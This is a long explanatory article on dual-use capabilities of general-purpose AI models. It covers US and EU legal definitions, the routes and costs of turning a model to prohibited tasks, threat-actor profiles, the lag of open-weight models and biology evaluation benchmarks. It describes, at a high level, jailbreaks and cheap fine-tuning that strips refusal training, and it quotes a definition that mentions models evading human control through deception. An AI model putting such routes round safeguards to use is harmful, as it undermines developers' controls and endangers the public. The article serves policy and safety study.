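# Dual-Use Capability of General-Purpose AI Models for Prohibited Tasks

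## What makes a general-purpose model dual-use?

A general-purpose AI model learns from a broad body of text, images or other data and can do many tasks without being built for each one. The same model may summarise a contract, correct a student's French, find a bug in a program and explain how a toxin acts on nerves. Some of these abilities are dual-use capabilities because they also help with prohibited tasks, which are tasks that treaties, laws or the model's developer forbid, such as making weapons or breaking into computer networks.

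The term "dual-use" comes from export control, where officials apply it to goods with both civilian and military applications. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives sensors, lasers and avionics as examples. An official can look up a laser's power and wavelength, but a model has no such fixed specification, because people who retrain it or give it better tools and instructions may bring out abilities it did not show at release. Such changes are called adaptation, whether they make a model better at a task or more likely to attempt it. The adaptation cost is the time, money, computation, data and skill the change takes.

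### How developers make a model and how people reach it

In the first stage of training, usually the most expensive, developers give the model an enormous collection of data and have it predict a hidden part of each piece, typically the next fragment of a sentence. This is called self-supervision, because the data already contains the right answers and nobody has to label it. After each round of predictions, the training software adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the next predictions slightly better. The total amount of computation is measured in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations.

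After pretraining, a model has learned chemistry, programming, virology and much else, but it makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it, which means they train it further on a smaller, chosen set of data. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches the model to decline certain requests. It changes how the model responds to a question about nerve agents but does not remove its knowledge of chemistry.

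Most people use a model as a hosted service. The developer keeps the model's parameters, also called weights, on its own computers, and users send requests through a website or programming interface. Other developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Commerce Department, describes the consequences of publishing weights. Outsiders can customise the model with far less skill and computing power than they would need to train one from scratch, and NTIA expected that gap to widen. The developer cannot take the model back. The French company Mistral AI, for example, released its model Mixtral 8x7b through BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol designed so that no single party could control it. Users can also run the model on their own machines,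 which protects private data such as a hospital's patient records but also keeps the developer from noticing misuse.

Users can sometimes get around a hosted model's safeguards too, with carefully worded prompts ("jailbreaks") or by fine-tuning the model through the developer's interface, where that is offered. Even so, NTIA judged that open-weight models have significantly fewer safeguards overall. Other arrangements, such as staged release or sharing weights only with vetted researchers, fall between hosting a model and releasing its weights openly.

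### The American definition

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023, printed in the Federal Register (2023), gave the subject its best-known legal term: the "dual-use foundation model". ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) To fall under the definition a model must:

- have learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision
- have at least tens of billions of parameters
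- be of use in a wide range of contexts
- be one that "exhibits, or could be easily modified to exhibit", high performance at tasks that seriously endanger national security, the nation's economic security, or public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks. A model might make it substantially easier for non-experts to design, synthesise, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons. It might enable powerful cyberattacks by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically, or evade human control through deception. The list is open, because the order introduces it with "such as". Under the order, a model still counts if its developer ships it with safeguards against these uses.

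The definition covers models that already exhibit the ability and models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" it. A model that fails every weapons question today can therefore still meet the definition, and testing it only in its current form cannot rule that out. Evaluators also have to try modifying the model or estimate what modification would do.

The order's definition does not quantify "easily" in hours, dollars or FLOP, or specify who must find the modification easy. A state laboratory and a student with one rented processor face very different obstacles to the same modification. The definition also leaves unclear whether modification means only retraining or includes connecting the model to a search engine. The order has no measure like breakout time, which nuclear analysts use for a comparable problem and which runs from the decision to break a limit to possession of the prohibited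 item.

Other words in the definition are just as loose. In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a response to draft guidance from the US standards agency NIST that borrowed the order's definition, Schuett, Williams and colleagues could not tell what "high levels of performance" meant. They estimated that developers had publicly released at least 180 models that met the conditions on size and self-supervision, or about 120 without narrow models such as those trained only on biological sequences. They thought that few of these, if any, posed serious risks at the time, but worried that companies would err on the side of caution anyway. They advised NIST to keep some of the ambiguity, since nobody knew for certain which models were dangerous, and to add clear examples of models that would and would not count. Models trained with more than 10^26 operations probably would, and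 image-only models probably would not. They also noted that some biological design tools have serious dual-use potential but are not foundation models. Developers have also tried to reduce the definition's ambiguity by setting their own capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which they say stronger safeguards apply.

The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, defines a general-purpose model by its generality alone, as one capable of "competently performing a wide range of distinct tasks". It deals with danger in a separate tier of "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. As a rough marker of generality, European Commission guidelines use more than 10^23 FLOP of training compute plus the ability to generate language, or to turn text into images or video. *Lineage Entries*, a set of commentaries on legal definitions of AI by Lenhart, Adams and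 colleagues, points out that the Commission never explained "competently".

President Trump rescinded the American order on 20 January 2025, less than fifteen months after it was issued. A further order that month, in the Federal Register (2025), instructed officials to review everything that agencies had done under the rescinded one. The definition remains, word for word, in NIST's glossary entry *dual-use foundation model*, which takes it from the agency's guidance on secure software development. The glossary is not binding, but a bill introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, the *AI Foundation Model Transparency Act of 2026*, also uses the phrase "could be easily modified to exhibit", again without a measure. The bill adds consumer protection and civil rights to the interests at risk. It exempts fully open-source models from its transparency rules, although outsiders can modify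 these models most freely.

The current administration has created a new category, the "covered frontier model." Under Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, which the Federal Register printed as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the National Security Agency decides which models qualify through a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Developers may then volunteer to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. According to the Center for American Progress in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), the administration reportedly settled the details in early August but did not publish them. They were still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing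 System* that outsiders did not know which models the framework covers. Whether the test accounts for later modification is therefore also unknown.

### Who prohibits a task

The main prohibitions on weapons come from treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 bars states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological agents in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification. The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats toxic chemicals as weapons unless their holders intend them for permitted purposes, such as industry, farming or medicine, and hold amounts that fit those purposes. Under both treaties, legality depends largely on purpose, so the same substance may be legal in one laboratory and illegal in another. The treaties bind states, which must then apply the prohibitions to their own citizens through national law.

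Criminal law covers much more than weapons. In the United States, breaking into a computer without authorisation is a crime, and the 2026 order directs the Attorney General to prioritise cases in which the intruder used AI. A security firm commits no crime when a client hires it to attack the client's own network, but the developer of an AI model may still forbid the work, perhaps because it cannot check the contract. Developers' rules are terms of service, which each company writes for itself and can change. For open-weight models, these terms take the form of licences, which NTIA notes can be hard to enforce.

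A government can also forbid what a developer allows. In June 2026, the US federal government banned foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, a model that the American company Anthropic had already released to the public. The Brennan Center (2026) called the episode chaotic. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, a commentary sharply critical of the decision, officials relied on export-control law and acted on a jailbreak report that apparently came from Amazon, without a formal test or an agreed threshold for what is too dangerous. The dispute was about who could use the model rather than any single task. People in disputes about dual-use models often argue about one thing with evidence about another, as happened here.

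### Can it, will it, and for whom?

Whether a model can do a task, whether it will, and who has access to it are separate questions. The Fable 5 affair raised all three. The Congressional Research Service, apparently referring to the same episode, describes a model with advanced cyber capabilities, which concerns what the model can do. A jailbreak report concerns what the model will do when a user tries to bypass its safeguards, and the ban dealt only with access.

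Confusing a model's ability with what the public can get from it leads to bad inferences in both directions. If a model declines to answer a question about a pathogen, that is evidence about its refusal training, but the model might still answer correctly once somebody had removed the refusals. Testers who want to measure ability therefore prefer a helpful-only model, a version without refusal training. If a helpful-only model scores very well on the same questions but exists only on a few computers inside the company that made it, the score is good evidence of ability but little evidence of what the public could do, since the public has neither that version nor its weights.

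The 2023 definition covers what a model can do and, through its closing sentence on safeguards, leaves out whether the model will do it. That seems right for a definition of capability, but it would be a poor guide to risk on its own, because access changes how much protection a model's refusals provide. The developer of a hosted model can watch for suspicious use, close accounts and repair failed safeguards. Once the weights are public, whoever downloads the model largely decides whether it will comply. For capability, compliance and access alike, NTIA's test is marginal risk, the risk that a model adds to what existing tools, including closed models, already make possible. A model that gives the public nothing beyond what a library book provides may be capable, compliant and available to everyone and still add very little risk.

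### One answer, two purposes

Even when the three questions are settled, the purpose of a request may remain unclear. For example, a researcher making a vaccine from a weakened virus needs to know which features of the virus make people ill so that she can remove them. Someone who wanted to make a virus more harmful would be interested in the same features. A clear and accurate explanation would help both of them, and it couldn't be reworded to help only one.

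The text of a request does not, by itself, show whether it belongs to permitted or prohibited work. Most of the evidence that would settle this is outside the conversation, such as who is asking, where they work, what materials they have ordered, and who supervises them. Treaty inspectors can check some of these facts, but a model usually has only the user's words, which may be false. A developer writing rules for such requests therefore has to choose between strict rules that turn away vaccine researchers, of whom there are many, and loose rules that occasionally help someone dangerous. How much an answer helps such a person depends on how far it goes beyond the textbooks and how much of the remaining work requires tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn at the bench and that written instructions convey badly.

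### Which uses belong in the definition?

*Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that the fixation on hypothetical chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons has hidden what armed forces already do with AI. The paper focuses on intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance (ISTAR). It cites Gospel, Lavender and Where's Daddy, systems that the Israeli military has used in Gaza, and argues that their error-prone use of personal data contributed to heavy civilian deaths.

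Commercial models learn from huge quantities of personal information, and outsiders can extract some of it by querying a model, without access to its weights. Khlaaf and colleagues want policymakers to take that information as seriously as data on weapons. They argue that rules about computing power or the release of weights don't address it. The 2023 order's reporting duties began at 10^26 operations, or 10^23 for models built mainly on biological sequence data, and almost no model had passed that threshold when they wrote. The duties did not cover military uses of smaller models. They want policymakers to consider removing personal data from training sets and keeping military systems separate from commercial models.

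Their evidence is stronger on military AI as a whole than on general-purpose models. They concede that none of the three systems in Gaza is a foundation model. For foundation models they rely largely on proposals and sales material, such as a suggestion that pictures from OpenAI's image generator DALL-E might help Pentagon computers find targets, or a contractor's offer to write targeting reports automatically from public sources. The definition does not exclude any of these uses, since its list is open and "security" is a broad word. The complaint has some force as a criticism of where officials and researchers have put their attention.

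One argument for keeping the CBRN focus is that a general-purpose model helps an untrained person more than it helps an army. An army already has analysts, satellites and purpose-built software, and Khlaaf and colleagues think narrow models do better at specific military jobs. An untrained person who wants to kill thousands of people has none of these and fits the order's wording about non-experts. Treaties also ban anyone from making biological or chemical weapons, so a tester can treat the task as forbidden, whereas targeting is lawful in some circumstances and a war crime in others. Finally, a definition that included every serious harm would soon apply to nearly every popular model, while Schuett and colleagues ask for rules in proportion to the risk.

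The two sides are partly using "dual-use" in different senses. Khlaaf and colleagues use it to mean civilian and military, as in export control, while in the CBRN debate it has come to mean permitted and prohibited. These senses call for different remedies, because making a model harder for amateurs to misuse does not restrain a government that has bought it for targeting, and military procurement rules do not stop amateurs. The permitted-and-prohibited sense is narrower and suits a study of how quickly someone could turn a model to prohibited work, as long as readers do not assume it covers everything that can go wrong.

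American policy has meanwhile moved away from both camps. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Tom's Hardware, in *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*, interprets the June order as a response to that model and others like it. The order's test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that is mediocre at hacking would not qualify as a covered frontier model, even if it is skilled at biological weapons work or picks targets from personal data.

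## How quickly can a model be turned to a prohibited task, and what decides the speed?

President Biden's 2023 order set no figure for "easily." Turning a model to a prohibited task can take anywhere from almost no time to many months, depending mostly on how much of the ability the model already has.

### Four routes, from least effort to most

Sometimes a model can already do a prohibited task because its training for ordinary work taught it the necessary skills. For example, a model that learns to repair programs also learns how programs break. A user then doesn't have to adapt the model and needs only access to it and a way past any refusals.

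Claude Mythos Preview, the Anthropic model that found thousands of software flaws in the spring of 2026, appears to be an example of this. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) write that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model for such work. They attribute the ability to general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy, and add that the same improvements make the model better at both patching flaws and exploiting them. They work for Anthropic, and outsiders cannot inspect the training data. The word "explicitly" also rules out only deliberate training. A large body of training code almost certainly includes many security bugs and their fixes, whether or not anyone meant to teach the model hacking. The statement is therefore better evidence of what Anthropic intended than of what the data contained.

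Anthropic's models quickly became better at exploiting software flaws. A month before Mythos Preview, Anthropic had described its previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, as far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. With Mythos Preview, Anthropic engineers who had no formal security training asked for a serious flaw in the evening and found a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) the next morning. *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), by Epoch AI, an independent research institute that tracks AI progress, put the model about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in writing exploits, with a likely range of three to thirteen months. Epoch AI was less sure about the model's gains in finding flaws. Anthropic had offered its partners up to $100 million in credits to search their own software, so the surge in discoveries may be due as much to spending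 as to the model's skill.

When a model can't do a task well enough on its own, people can give it tools, instructions or more computation while it runs, without changing its parameters. The added software, called scaffolding, lets the model plan, run other programs and act on their output. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) describes CRISPR-GPT, a system of cooperating language-model agents that plans gene-editing work. Junior researchers used it to edit genes successfully. The paper also cites evidence that scaffolding can bring out help that the underlying model would otherwise withhold.

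The amount of computation available when a model is used also matters. Models read and write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a larger token budget lets a model try more approaches or pursue one for longer. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026), a master's project at Tsinghua University, cites work by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in which larger budgets were associated with higher success on cyber tasks. Earlier evaluators had tested with small budgets and so underestimated what an attacker who could pay for more tokens could do.

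The cost of a single successful run can understate the cost of this route. Carlini and colleagues ran Mythos Preview about a thousand times on OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, and spent just under $20,000. The run that found the most serious flaw, which was 27 years old, cost less than $50. Nobody could have known in advance which run would find it, so the cost of finding the flaw is closer to that of the whole search, which also produced several dozen other findings.

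In 2023 Davidson, Denain, Villalobos and Bas tried to put improvements of this kind on one scale in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*. Their measure, the compute-equivalent gain, is the factor by which a developer would have to increase training computation to get the same improvement. If a model trained with 10^24 FLOP performs as well with a web browser as a model trained with 5 × 10^24 FLOP does without one, the browser's gain is 5. Most of the techniques they surveyed had gains above 5, and some had gains above 20, while fine-tuning typically cost less than 1 per cent as much as the original training. They used published results rather than new experiments, and the figures apply to the models and benchmarks of the time. Each gain also applies only to the task on which it was measured, because a tool such as a calculator can help a model with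 arithmetic but not with translation.

Developers have since built much of this scaffolding into their products. Carlini and colleagues used only Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and a one-paragraph instruction. An outsider in 2026 therefore starts with some of the gain that an outsider in 2023 had to build scaffolding to get. The AISI work on token budgets suggests that letting a model use more tokens on a task still adds to that gain.

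Fine-tuning on the subject takes more effort, because someone has to find suitable examples and know how to train a model. Fine-tuning can also be used only to undo a model's refusal training, which anyone who holds the weights can do cheaply. NTIA's *Public Safety*, a chapter of the agency's 2024 report on open weights, cites a 2023 case in which this cost less than $200. Undoing refusal training makes the model willing to help with prohibited tasks but doesn't add skill, which costs more. Zhang estimates that large-scale malicious fine-tuning, the kind OpenAI tried on its own gpt-oss models before releasing them, costs between $1 million and $10 million.

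Adding an ability that training left out is the most laborious route, but even this can go quickly when the data exists. Somebody fine-tuned Evo, an open-weight model of DNA, on the protein shells of adeno-associated viruses, which infect people, less than a month after its release, according to a comment from the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security quoted by NTIA. The Center concluded that a developer's choice to leave out dangerous abilities is "far from final" once the weights are public. Researchers later put withheld virus data back into a successor, Evo 2, with modest results. If the data does not exist, the actor has to produce it by experiment, and the route is then as slow as the laboratory work.

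### Where the time goes

Adapting a model has up to five parts: getting access to the model, assembling data, computing, engineering, and checking whether the result works. Computing often takes the least time, but news reports usually give that figure because a machine records it.

A harmless example with invented figures shows why. A small charity wants to translate health leaflets into a language that has 3,000 speakers and that open-weight models barely know. It downloads one of these models and hires a programmer at $400 a day and two bilingual speakers at $100 a day each. The speakers each translate 40 sentences a day until they have 4,800 sentence pairs. The programmer then fine-tunes the model three times. Each run takes a day and costs $200. After each run, the speakers check 400 of the model's translations, again at 40 a day each, and mark the errors so that the programmer knows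 what to change.

| Part of the adaptation | Working days | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Getting access | 1 | $400 |
| Assembling data | 60 | $12,000 |
| Engineering | 5 | $2,000 |
| Computing (three runs) | 3 | $600 |
| Checking (three rounds) | 15 | $3,000 |
| Total | 84 | $18,000 |

Data and checking take 75 of the 84 days and $15,000 of the $18,000. Processors twice as fast would save the charity a day and a half. Six speakers instead of two would finish the translating in 20 days and all the checking in 5, cutting the total to 34 days for the same total wages. If a missionary society had already published 4,800 suitable sentence pairs, the job would take 24 days with the original two speakers. Each further round of training would add six days, five of them spent reading.

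The balance is different for prohibited tasks, especially in checking the results, which a machine can do in much of computer security. Carlini and colleagues concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, partly because an automatic tool separates real errors from imaginary ones almost perfectly. They used the tool with Opus 4.6 and sent 112 bugs to the makers of the Firefox browser, all of which were real. An attacker with such a tool can discard thousands of failures without reading them, so checking takes far less time than the charity's fifteen days of reading.

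Most of the important work in biology and chemistry has no such shortcut. A model may give a plausible design or plan, but someone still needs equipment, materials and tacit knowledge to make and test the result. Chan and colleagues conclude that AI so far helps mainly with digital rather than physical tasks, and report that no published study has shown an AI system designing a new human pathogen and carrying it through to experimental validation. Times measured in a field that has the shortcut are therefore a poor guide to times in biology and chemistry, and vice versa.

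### The six-hour figure

The 2022 toxic-molecule study is a good test of the five-part breakdown. Fabio Urbina and Sean Ekins were among the scientists behind it, according to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*. Their drug-design company's model normally gives molecules a lower score if they are likely to be toxic, and for the study they reversed that scoring. According to *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review of drug design, the model produced tens of thousands of candidate molecules in under six hours, including known chemical-warfare agents and new structures with even higher predicted toxicity.

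Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The scientists withheld the operational detail and published the result as a warning. *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022), a notice from King's College London, a co-author's university, describes a thought experiment that became a computational proof. The team later briefed the White House science office.

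The six hours are computing time only. The company already owned the model, and it had the data and software for predicting toxicity because drug designers need to predict toxicity in order to avoid it. The work required little engineering beyond the change of preference. An outsider without the model would have needed far longer. Nobody checked the results, so even the company could not have said after six hours whether any new molecule would behave as predicted. The figure also does not carry over to chatbots, because the model was a specialised tool for designing molecules, not a general-purpose one.

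The 2026 review is roughly right that the study showed how easily people can redirect such a search and how much it yields, but did not show that any particular structure is toxic. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, objected that the world already has more than enough chemical agents without AI inventing new ones. That is a fair point about marginal risk, because a person who cannot make a known agent gains little from a long list of unknown ones. But it does not change the finding about speed, which applies to any field where the ordinary work is predicting a harm in order to avoid it.

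### What makes the job longer or shorter

Starting with a stronger model can save more time than improving the fine-tuning. In one of Anthropic's exploit-writing experiments, Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. When Anthropic repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, the model succeeded 181 times. In the translation example, if the charity's model had already learned a closely related language and needed only a third of the sentence pairs, the speakers would spend 20 days on data instead of 60, and the whole job would take 44 days.

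The distance between the task and the model's training matters for the same reason, but it is easy to misjudge. In biology, Chan and colleagues distinguish separate achievements, from predicting what a protein does, through designing one that works, to producing a whole genome and then a viable organism. A model that is good at one of these may be poor at the next. Scientists have used Evo models to generate complete genomes for phages, viruses that infect bacteria, and sixteen of the phages were viable. Other researchers found that Evo 2's working phage genomes stay close to natural sequences. The phage result therefore does not show that the models are close to producing a dangerous human virus.

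NTIA expected fine-tuning to be most useful to groups that regularly carry out cyber operations, because their work gives them plenty of training data and somewhere to experiment. An amateur with the same model and processors would first have to obtain both. NTIA thought confidential or carefully curated data could have a similar effect on chemical and biological work.

The form of access determines which routes are available. The developer of a hosted model controls fine-tuning, and NTIA notes that the developer can screen the data customers send in and add its own safety examples. With open weights, all four routes are available. Chan and colleagues point to insiders, who can get around identity checks and monitoring that would stop an outsider. An insider at a company with an unreleased model might therefore need less time than a better-trained outsider.

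### Who is doing it

Zhang describes a threat actor (anyone who might deliberately cause harm) by six attributes and divides each into four or five tiers. He wrote the scheme for people who design tests. The last column below extends it to adaptation time.

| Attribute | Lowest tier | Highest tier | Main effect on an adaptation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Writes prompts in existing interfaces | Makes breakthroughs in the field | Which routes are possible; engineering time |
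| Prior domain knowledge | None that is relevant | Intuitive mastery | Choice of data; checking |
| Organisational capacity | One person or a handful | An institution of 100 or more | How much work can go on at once |
| Operational infrastructure | Publicly available resources | Large facilities of its own | Computing; physical tests |
| Financial capacity | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million | Number of attempts; data and help for hire |
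| Time horizon | Under a day | Over six months | Whether the slower routes are worth starting |

One of Zhang's worked profiles is a radicalised graduate researcher in microbiology who works alone, has access to a shared university laboratory, can spend less than $1,000 and has been preparing for months. This person knows the subject well enough to judge a model's answers, and so can check them on paper quickly. The estimate would be very different for someone without the training but otherwise in the same position, who could not tell a sound answer from a confidently worded mistake and would have to learn the subject or find someone who knows it.

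Small differences in technical skill matter as much. Zhang describes this researcher as having little experience of AI beyond consumer chat services, which fits the lowest tier, but rates the researcher in the second tier, among people who run models on machines they control. The mismatch looks like a slip, but it matters because a researcher in the lowest tier depends on a hosted service, with its refusals and monitoring, while one in the second tier can run an open-weight model in private. People two tiers higher, in Zhang's "expert" tier, can also alter the weights, and so can fine-tune the model.

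His other profile is a gang of five criminals seeking money, with a time horizon of a day to a week. They have between $50,000 and $1 million, rented equipment and a good working knowledge of AI tools. They could pay for a search on the scale of Anthropic's $20,000 run if they had a model good enough to make it worthwhile, but they would not begin sixty days of data collection. The collection would become feasible if they had six months, while a budget of $1,000 would cover perhaps a twentieth of the search.

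Past attacks give a rough idea of which profiles are realistic. Zhang cites a study of forty jihadist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000 in 2026 money. At the other extreme, the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo spent the equivalent of about $69 million on its sarin programme. In 272 American terrorism cases with usable dates, one in five plots took no more than ten days to plan, and almost all took less than three years. These attackers did not use modern AI, so the figures show how much money and time such people have been willing to spend, but not how much they would need to adapt a model.

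Developers mostly describe these actors vaguely. Among the twelve companies whose published safety policies Zhang compared, Magic, which builds AI for programming, was unusually specific. Its policy describes a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Others mention "low skilled" or "well-resourced" actors without defining the terms, and some policies describe no actor at all. Major developers of open-weight models, such as DeepSeek and MiniMax, have largely published nothing on the subject, although, unlike developers of closed models, they cannot withdraw a released model if they have misjudged it.

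### Waiting instead of adapting

An actor who can wait may not need to adapt a model at all. If a closed model has an ability today, an open-weight model will probably have it before long, and the actor can download that one. The wait depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models had lagged behind the frontier by an average of four months since January. The estimate used its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. An earlier estimate was three months, a difference too small to show a trend. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated the lag for cyber tasks alone. Two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months earlier. Through most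 of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

The charity's 84 working days come to about four months. If the best closed model already translated the valley's language well, the charity might do just as well to wait for an open-weight model that could do the same, and keep its $18,000. Waiting would be risky because an average over many benchmarks may not hold for one small language. An attacker who waits for an open-weight model to manage one unusual task takes the same risk.

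Waiting for an open model requires no effort or money from the actor, but it gives defenders time to prepare. Software companies have roughly four to seven months to fix the flaws a closed model can find before a comparable open model is available to anyone. According to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, AISI warned that the shrinking gap leaves defenders less time to prepare. Open models are also much cheaper to run, so actors with smaller budgets can afford large searches.

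The real lag may be longer than these figures. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong post, compares scores on public and private benchmarks and concludes that the public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. If that is right, Epoch's four months would become nearly eight. But the post also notes that people who test open models privately may rent them from services that run them badly, which would make the gap look larger than it is. AISI's narrower estimate comes from its own evaluations, so the correction may not apply to it.

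An average lag is also least reliable just after a sudden advance. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, so AISI's figure of four to seven months would put an open-weight equivalent between early August and early November. But if Mythos Preview was seven months ahead of trend at writing exploits, as Epoch estimated, open-weight developers had further to go than usual. In July, AISI and its American counterpart CAISI tested Kimi K3, a new model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) places it significantly below the most recent frontier models on cyber tasks. Kimi K3 did outperform GLM-5.2, so open-weight models were still improving.

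Not every actor can wait out the four-month lag. A gang that wants its money within a week cannot, and neither can the one plotter in five who acts within ten days. State programmes can, but they may already have specialists and tools that do the job as well, so they gain less by waiting. Waiting makes the most difference to people like Zhang's graduate researcher, who have months to spare and little money. They may meet few refusals when the model arrives. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that Kimi K3's safeguards did not block exploit development or offensive cyber operations in the two institutes' tests.

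## How is the capability tested in the model itself?

A test score measures only how a model did on certain questions or exercises, so a claim about weapons needs further assumptions. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with the company's newest model in September, makes typical ones. GPT-6 Astra does better than most experts on written questions about laboratory work that has gone wrong, which OpenAI takes as evidence that the model can troubleshoot such work. OpenAI also hypothesises that troubleshooting and tacit knowledge are among the main obstacles for a novice trying to produce a known biological threat. If both assumptions are right, the model could give that novice meaningful help, so OpenAI treats it as highly capable in biology and chemistry.

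This reasoning can fail at any step. The test questions may have been in the model's training data. The model may troubleshoot a failed experiment well when a virologist describes it precisely, but badly when a novice describes it vaguely. Or the novice may get stuck on something else, such as obtaining materials. OpenAI calls its conclusion precautionary and accepts that laboratory trials with people may change it.

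Testers use harmless stand-in tasks, because having a model help make a real weapon would be dangerous and usually illegal, and publishing real weapons questions with a marking key would help people trying to build weapons. For one such task, OpenAI obtained unpublished measurements of how well proteins from three bat coronaviruses let a virus enter the cells of various mammals. Academics had made the measurements with altered viruses that cannot reproduce. The model Astra had to predict results it had not seen, and scored 0.42, below OpenAI's provisional pass mark of 0.75.

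Ranking existing proteins is easier than designing a new one, so a poor score is some evidence that the model can't design one either, though a good score would not show that it can. The inference from a poor score also depends on the stand-in task using the same skills as the prohibited task, which is a matter of judgement. OpenAI set the pass mark after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts.

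### Written tests in biology

The best-known test of practical virology is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from the Center for AI Safety and SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 experts contributed more than 500 questions from their laboratory experience. Review, editing and trials with non-experts reduced these to 322, of which 221 include an image. The test covers methods with dual-use potential but leaves out overtly hazardous material.

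Each question describes a laboratory situation and lists four to ten statements. In the version that OpenAI uses, the model gets credit only if it picks every true statement and no false one. A guess is therefore unlikely to be right, since four statements allow 16 combinations and ten allow 1,024. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reports that, under this marking, 36 virologists averaged only 22.1 per cent, although they had internet access and answered questions in their own specialities. OpenAI's older model o3 scored 43.8 per cent. In April 2026, SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0 per cent, higher than any of the experts. Astra has since scored 55.8 per cent.

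LAB-Bench, from the research organisation FutureHouse, covers biology research more broadly. For its ProtocolQA questions, FutureHouse put serious errors into common published protocols (written laboratory procedures). Each question describes the bad result, and the model has to say how to fix the procedure. The questions were originally multiple-choice, but OpenAI rewrote 108 of them to require a short written answer, which is harder because the model can't recognise the right answer in a list of options.

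OpenAI added two tests of its own. For TroubleshootingBench, scientists with doctorates wrote out 52 procedures they had used and three questions about each. If a procedure came from a publication, they changed several of its steps. The other test, written with the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, has 60 multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge. The answers are supposed to be known only to people who have tried the procedure or who know someone in the field.

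| Test | Expert mark | Astra, refusals counted as wrong | Astra, refusals counted as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| ProtocolQA, written answers | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

The expert mark is the score of an expert at about the 80th percentile, except on the tacit-knowledge test, where it is the score of the experts' most common answers.

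The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) tests theoretical knowledge useful for hazardous work. According to AI Frontiers' *AIs Are Disseminating Expert-Level Virology Skills*, experts score 60 per cent on it and OpenAI's o1, a model from 2024, scored about 87 per cent, which leaves newer models little room to improve. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* reports the same saturation in most multiple-choice biology tests, except the VCT. Researchers designed WMDP mainly to develop ways of making models "unlearn" hazardous information, so a high score is not good evidence of practical laboratory skill.

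### What it means to beat the experts

A score above the experts' shows that a model can combine specialist knowledge that few individuals have and apply it to a well-described problem, which would help someone whose experiment keeps failing. Such a score doesn't show that the model is reliable, because Astra still gets more than a third of the VCT wrong even if every refusal counts as correct.

The expert baseline also depends on who took the test and which questions they answered. Astra beat the baseline on TroubleshootingBench, which uses unpublished procedures, but not on well-known published procedures. If the model were reciting its training data, one would expect the reverse. More likely, the experts were at a disadvantage on TroubleshootingBench because they had to diagnose someone else's private method. SecureBio often gives an expert only part of a test, so some comparisons rest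 on few answers. On one of its other tests, a single expert outscored GPT-5.5 after answering two questions.

Written questions also leave out much of the lab work. The person who wrote the question has already noticed that the cells look wrong and decided which details matter. A novice at the bench would have to do both, then carry out the advice by hand and judge whether it had worked. Testing whether a model helps with these steps requires trials with people.

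### When the model does the work

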